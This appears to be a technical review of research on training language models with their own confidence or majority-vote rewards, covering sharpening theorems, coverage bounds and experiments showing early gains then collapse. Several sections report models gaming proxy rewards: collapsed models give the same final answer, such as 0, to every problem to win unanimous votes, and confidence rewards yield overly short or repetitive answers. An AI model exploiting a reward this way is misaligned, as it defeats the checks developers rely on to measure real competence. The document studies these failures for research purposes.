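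Liu also tracked 17 features of the text to test whether rare items disappear first. In GPT-2's output, question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Across all five models, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with a feature's grammatical complexity and only 0.23 with its rarity. Fine-tuning on human text produced no such pattern with complexity.

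Simple counting models can't explain this, because they treat every word or phrase as a separate item and track only its frequency. The alternative is far from settled. Liu assigned the complexity levels by hand, the correlation for GPT-2 alone wasn't statistically significant, and exclamation marks, which belong to the simplest level, fell by 99%.

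## Limit results for models that reward their own confident answers

Training a model on its own output causes systematic drift if the training favors some samples over others, but not if it uses exact samples. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that moves probability onto the answers a model rates most highly. The rating might be an answer's probability under the model, its agreement with the model's other answers, or a grade the model writes when prompted to judge it.

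Sharpening adds no outside information, but Huang and colleagues propose that it could still improve a model because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A language model can quickly compute the probability of any given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token of a two-token answer is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, while one token follows B 90% of the time. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 6%, but the most probable answer starts with B and has probability 36%.

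One remedy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Huang and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the selected answers so that it can produce such answers in one attempt instead of many.

### How often the most likely answer must appear

The cost of this method depends on how well the starting model π₀ covers its own most likely answer, y\*(x). Huang and colleagues measure this with the coefficient

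C = E[1 / π₀(y\*(x) | x)],

which is the number of samples needed to see y\*, averaged over prompts. If y\* has a probability of 10% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, C is (10 + 1,000) / 2 = 505.

Suppose the goal is a model that gives y\* a probability above one half on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, so that greedy decoding is certain to find y\* on those prompts. With |Π| possible models, the method needs on the order of C · log|Π| / ε² samples in total. This guarantee assumes realizability, here meaning that some model in the class reproduces the distribution of the selected answers. In the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of answers per prompt can reach the goal with far fewer samples.

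For long answers, C can be very large. If each of 100 tokens in y\* has a probability of 95%, the whole answer appears about once in 170 samples. With 500 such tokens, it appears less than once in 100 billion. Huang and colleagues also prove a version that accepts answers almost as likely as y\*, which needs much less coverage. They report that 50 samples from their models nearly always included a correct answer, and take this as evidence that coverage is good in practice. But many different texts can express a correct answer, so this is weak evidence of how often the single most likely text appears.

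Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a model by using log π₀(y | x) as the reward. The best policy for the RLHF objective is then proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Huang and colleagues show that, for some model classes, deliberate exploration during training removes the dependence on C.

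### Selecting likely answers in practice

Huang and colleagues first tested selection without training. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models on tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and kept the most probable. The chosen answers were more accurate than a single random sample for every model and task, and often more accurate than greedy decoding. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

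More samples sometimes made the results worse. Some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, selection favored short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities but leave out the reasoning that helps a model reach the right result. Selecting by majority vote or average log-probability per token usually gave larger gains.

The team then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school mathematics. Mistral 7B gained 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. The team had picked combinations of model and task where selection already worked well, and they reported the best checkpoint from each run. The results therefore show that training can capture the benefit of sampling, but they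 don't show how often it will.

### The majority-vote theorem

Majority-vote training samples several answers to each problem and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out the eventual result of this training for a single problem.

With this reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises answers that match the majority by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to all others. If their total share is p, one full update gives

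p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p).

With β = 1, if the most common answer starts with a 40% share, its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three updates, and its share rises to 64%, 83% and 93%. In the limit, its share reaches 100%. The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so if the 40% answer is wrong and the right one starts at 20%, the right answer's share falls to 12%, 6% and 2%.

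The theorem's stated assumptions are that the majority answer never changes and that every update increases its share. These don't guarantee that the share approaches 100%, because the increases could shrink and leave it short, so the proof also requires each update to cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. If that fraction is a tenth and β = 1, the share of the other answers eventually shrinks by about 6% per update.

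The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the current policy at each update. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the share in the example would stop at 64%. This difference matters less when the penalty is weak, since a single full update with β = 0.1 already raises the share to 99.99%. The standard runs by He and colleagues had no penalty. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, which is unsurprising because the corresponding factor, e^200, would make almost any majority answer nearly certain.

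To check the assumptions, the researchers chose four mathematics problems and trained a model separately on each, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer to each problem never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached at least 98.5% by step 50.

These conditions are much more favorable than those of ordinary training, which used eight samples per vote and thousands of problems. If one answer has a probability of 40% and another 30%, the second appears more often than the first in 29% of eight-sample votes, but in fewer than one in 10,000 votes with 1,024 samples. The test also leaves out any effect that training on one problem has on others.

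### Early gains and later collapse

If the assumptions hold for every problem, final accuracy should match that of the starting model's majority vote. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the starting model gives the right answer 50% of the time, and it is the model's most common answer. On the other 40, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy then starts at 38% and ends at 60%, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to fall afterward.

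He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO dataset of about 17,000 competition problems and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as true labels or better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples affected when accuracy declined but rarely prevented the decline. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

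Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already reported this pattern in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as fast with majority-vote rewards as with true labels, but on DAPO its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) followed with a proposition much like He and colleagues' theorem. Both theoretical results therefore explain a known failure, which later experiments found again. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one model writes problems and another learns from its own majority votes. Accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and later declined.

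The theorem correctly predicts the early direction, but the collapse violates its first assumption. After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after finding the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed. It is very unlikely that 0 was the original majority answer to both questions.

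A model can earn the maximum reward by settling on its original majority answer to each problem, or by giving the same answer to every problem. The theorem leads to the first outcome because it treats each problem separately. A real network trained on many problems can instead learn a single behavior that earns the reward on all of them.

The effect of dataset size supports this explanation. He et al. trained for 600 steps on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, although the theorem does not depend on the number of problems. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse when they trained on a test set of 30 problems. They suggest that the model quickly settles on an answer to each problem, after which the rewards no longer differ and training no longer changes the model.

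Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse by taking majority votes from the starting model once and keeping them as fixed labels. Training was then much more stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that answers 0 to everything earns a reward only where the label is 0. *Co-rewarding* also kept voting accuracy stable by using rephrasings of each question. A constant answer would still win every vote across rephrasings, so the stability must come from the path training takes rather than a change in the best possible reward.

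Rewards based on confidence fail in other ways. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. All these rewards sharpen the model, but a developer can't use a theorem about the limit to predict which of these faults will appear first.

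### Training on wrong answers can correct other problems

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems, using average log-probability as the reward. This sharpening mostly strengthened what the model already preferred. In 22 of 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident. Two runs changed a wrong answer to a right one, and one did the reverse.

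Rewarding wrong answers on some problems could still improve accuracy on others. The team chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong and trained a separate model on each. All six models learned to solve the same two unseen problems, which the original model had got wrong. Those two may have been unusually easy to correct, since they were also the two that the model learned to solve when trained on them directly. A broader test trained a model on 32 problems with wrong majority answers. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved.

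Training can also raise a model's accuracy above the limit the theorem implies. The majority vote of 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of 30 competition problems. After majority-vote training on those problems, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If the majority answers had never changed, accuracy couldn't have stayed above 50.8% as training continued indefinitely.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on shared parameters. Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and wrong labels matter when many of them push the model in the same direction.

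Suppose that each problem's gradient under true labels has length 1, and that any two of these gradients have a cosine of 0.02, close to what the team measured on problems with a correct majority. For B problems, the sum has a length of

√(B · (1 + 0.02 · (B − 1))),

or 39.5 for a batch of 256. Now let 30% of the labels be wrong, each adding an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The 77 errors add up to about √77, or 8.8, which is 22% of the true-label update. With ten times as many problems, the ratio falls to 8%. But if any two errors also have a cosine of 0.02, the ratio never falls below 30%, however large the batch.

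Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward. After correcting for limited samples, they estimated that the majority-vote and true-label updates point in the same direction, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error for all five models measured. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random also preserved the direction, but flipping about the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered the cosine to −0.13. Unlike the majority-vote theorem, this account identifies which property of the errors matters and gives a way to measure it.

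They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples.

The account is strongest for short runs. Errors from different steps were slightly correlated and accumulated somewhat faster than random errors would. A 20-step run is too short to show the kind of collapse seen in longer runs. Answering 0 to every problem would be an extreme case of a shared error. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gains from wrong labels may have little to do with the labels' content.

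### Guarantees of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study repeated rounds of training in which the reward is the current model's log-probability. In each round the model writes pairs of answers, and a DPO-style update fits the difference in their rewards. They define failure as the final model giving its own most likely answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which this happens is at most

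1 / (γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

after T rounds with n pairs each. Here κ₀ is the same quantity as Huang and colleagues' C for the starting model. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The theorem also assumes realizability.

Fu and colleagues show that a single round of training can fail often when κ₀ is large compared with n. They emphasize that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model. But c covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ can never be larger than 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound, and a poor starting model still weakens the guarantee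 through c. If the least certain top answer has a probability of 1%, the bracket is at most 20 after one round and at least 10 after any number of rounds. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the bound falls below 100% only when n is above 40,000, again ignoring constants.

The definition of failure is a larger problem for the title, because a model that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty never fails by that definition. The model's top answer may also change from round to round, whereas Huang and colleagues define sharpening by the starting model's top answer. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds aim at internal consistency rather than at any outside preference. Under its assumptions, their theorem can support the claim that self-rewarding makes a model confident, but explaining why the model gets better requires the further premise that confident answers tend to be good.

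Considerable evidence supports that premise in mathematics and similar subjects. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task they examined. This comparison pooled all questions, so it partly reflects easy questions on which a model is both confident and right. Their best-of-50 test is stronger evidence because it compares answers to the same question. In one of Wilson and colleagues' tests, majority-vote rewards disagreed with the true rewards for only 7.5% of answers.

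However, the premise can stop being true during training. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, accuracy among the most confident answers fell as the model trained on its own output, and in the collapsed models complete agreement was no longer evidence of correctness. How a method measures confidence also matters. In Wilson and colleagues' test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, rewarding the model's certainty about each token produced an update whose cosine similarity to the true-label update was 0.90, compared with 0.997 for majority voting. Correcting for length raised the figure for certainty to 0.97, but it was only 0.76 to 0.79 for two instruction-tuned Llama models.

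Fu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which self-rewarding models improved quickly and then levelled off, as the paper's exponential term would suggest, but many other processes produce such a curve. The best-known self-rewarding systems also ask the model to judge its answers in writing, and that judgement can differ from the probability the model assigns to the answer.

### Rewards from outside checkers

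He et al. contrast intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own confidence or agreement, with external rewards, such as those from a program that runs code or checks a proof. The same formula applies to both, but a perfect checker multiplies the odds of the correct answer instead of the most popular one. With β = 1, a correct answer that starts at 20% rises to 40%, 65% and 83% over three full updates, even if a wrong answer starts at 40%. Unlike intrinsic rewards, a perfect checker does not give the full reward to a model that gives the same answer to every problem.

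True labels led to better results in longer comparisons. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training reached about 75% of the final performance of training with true labels. Wilson and colleagues found a difference after only 20 steps. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote on 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. The gap was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with true labels. So majority-vote training mainly made the model better at giving its majority answer on the first attempt, as the sharpening account predicts.

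He et al. also tested a reward between the two kinds. In Countdown puzzles, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which is harder than checking a proposed solution. They had the model check its own solutions by following a list of instructions, and this worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. The accuracy of the rewards dropped around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. They class this as an external reward, but the model still does the checking, and its reliability varied. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two versions of the instructions, whereas the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

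Training with an outside checker still requires coverage. If a model finds the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, eight samples will include it less than 1% of the time, and the checker will usually have nothing to reward. Checkers can also be incomplete. Software tests that miss a fault reward programs that contain it, so the tests become another proxy reward. The same error could recur across many problems, and larger batches would not remove it.
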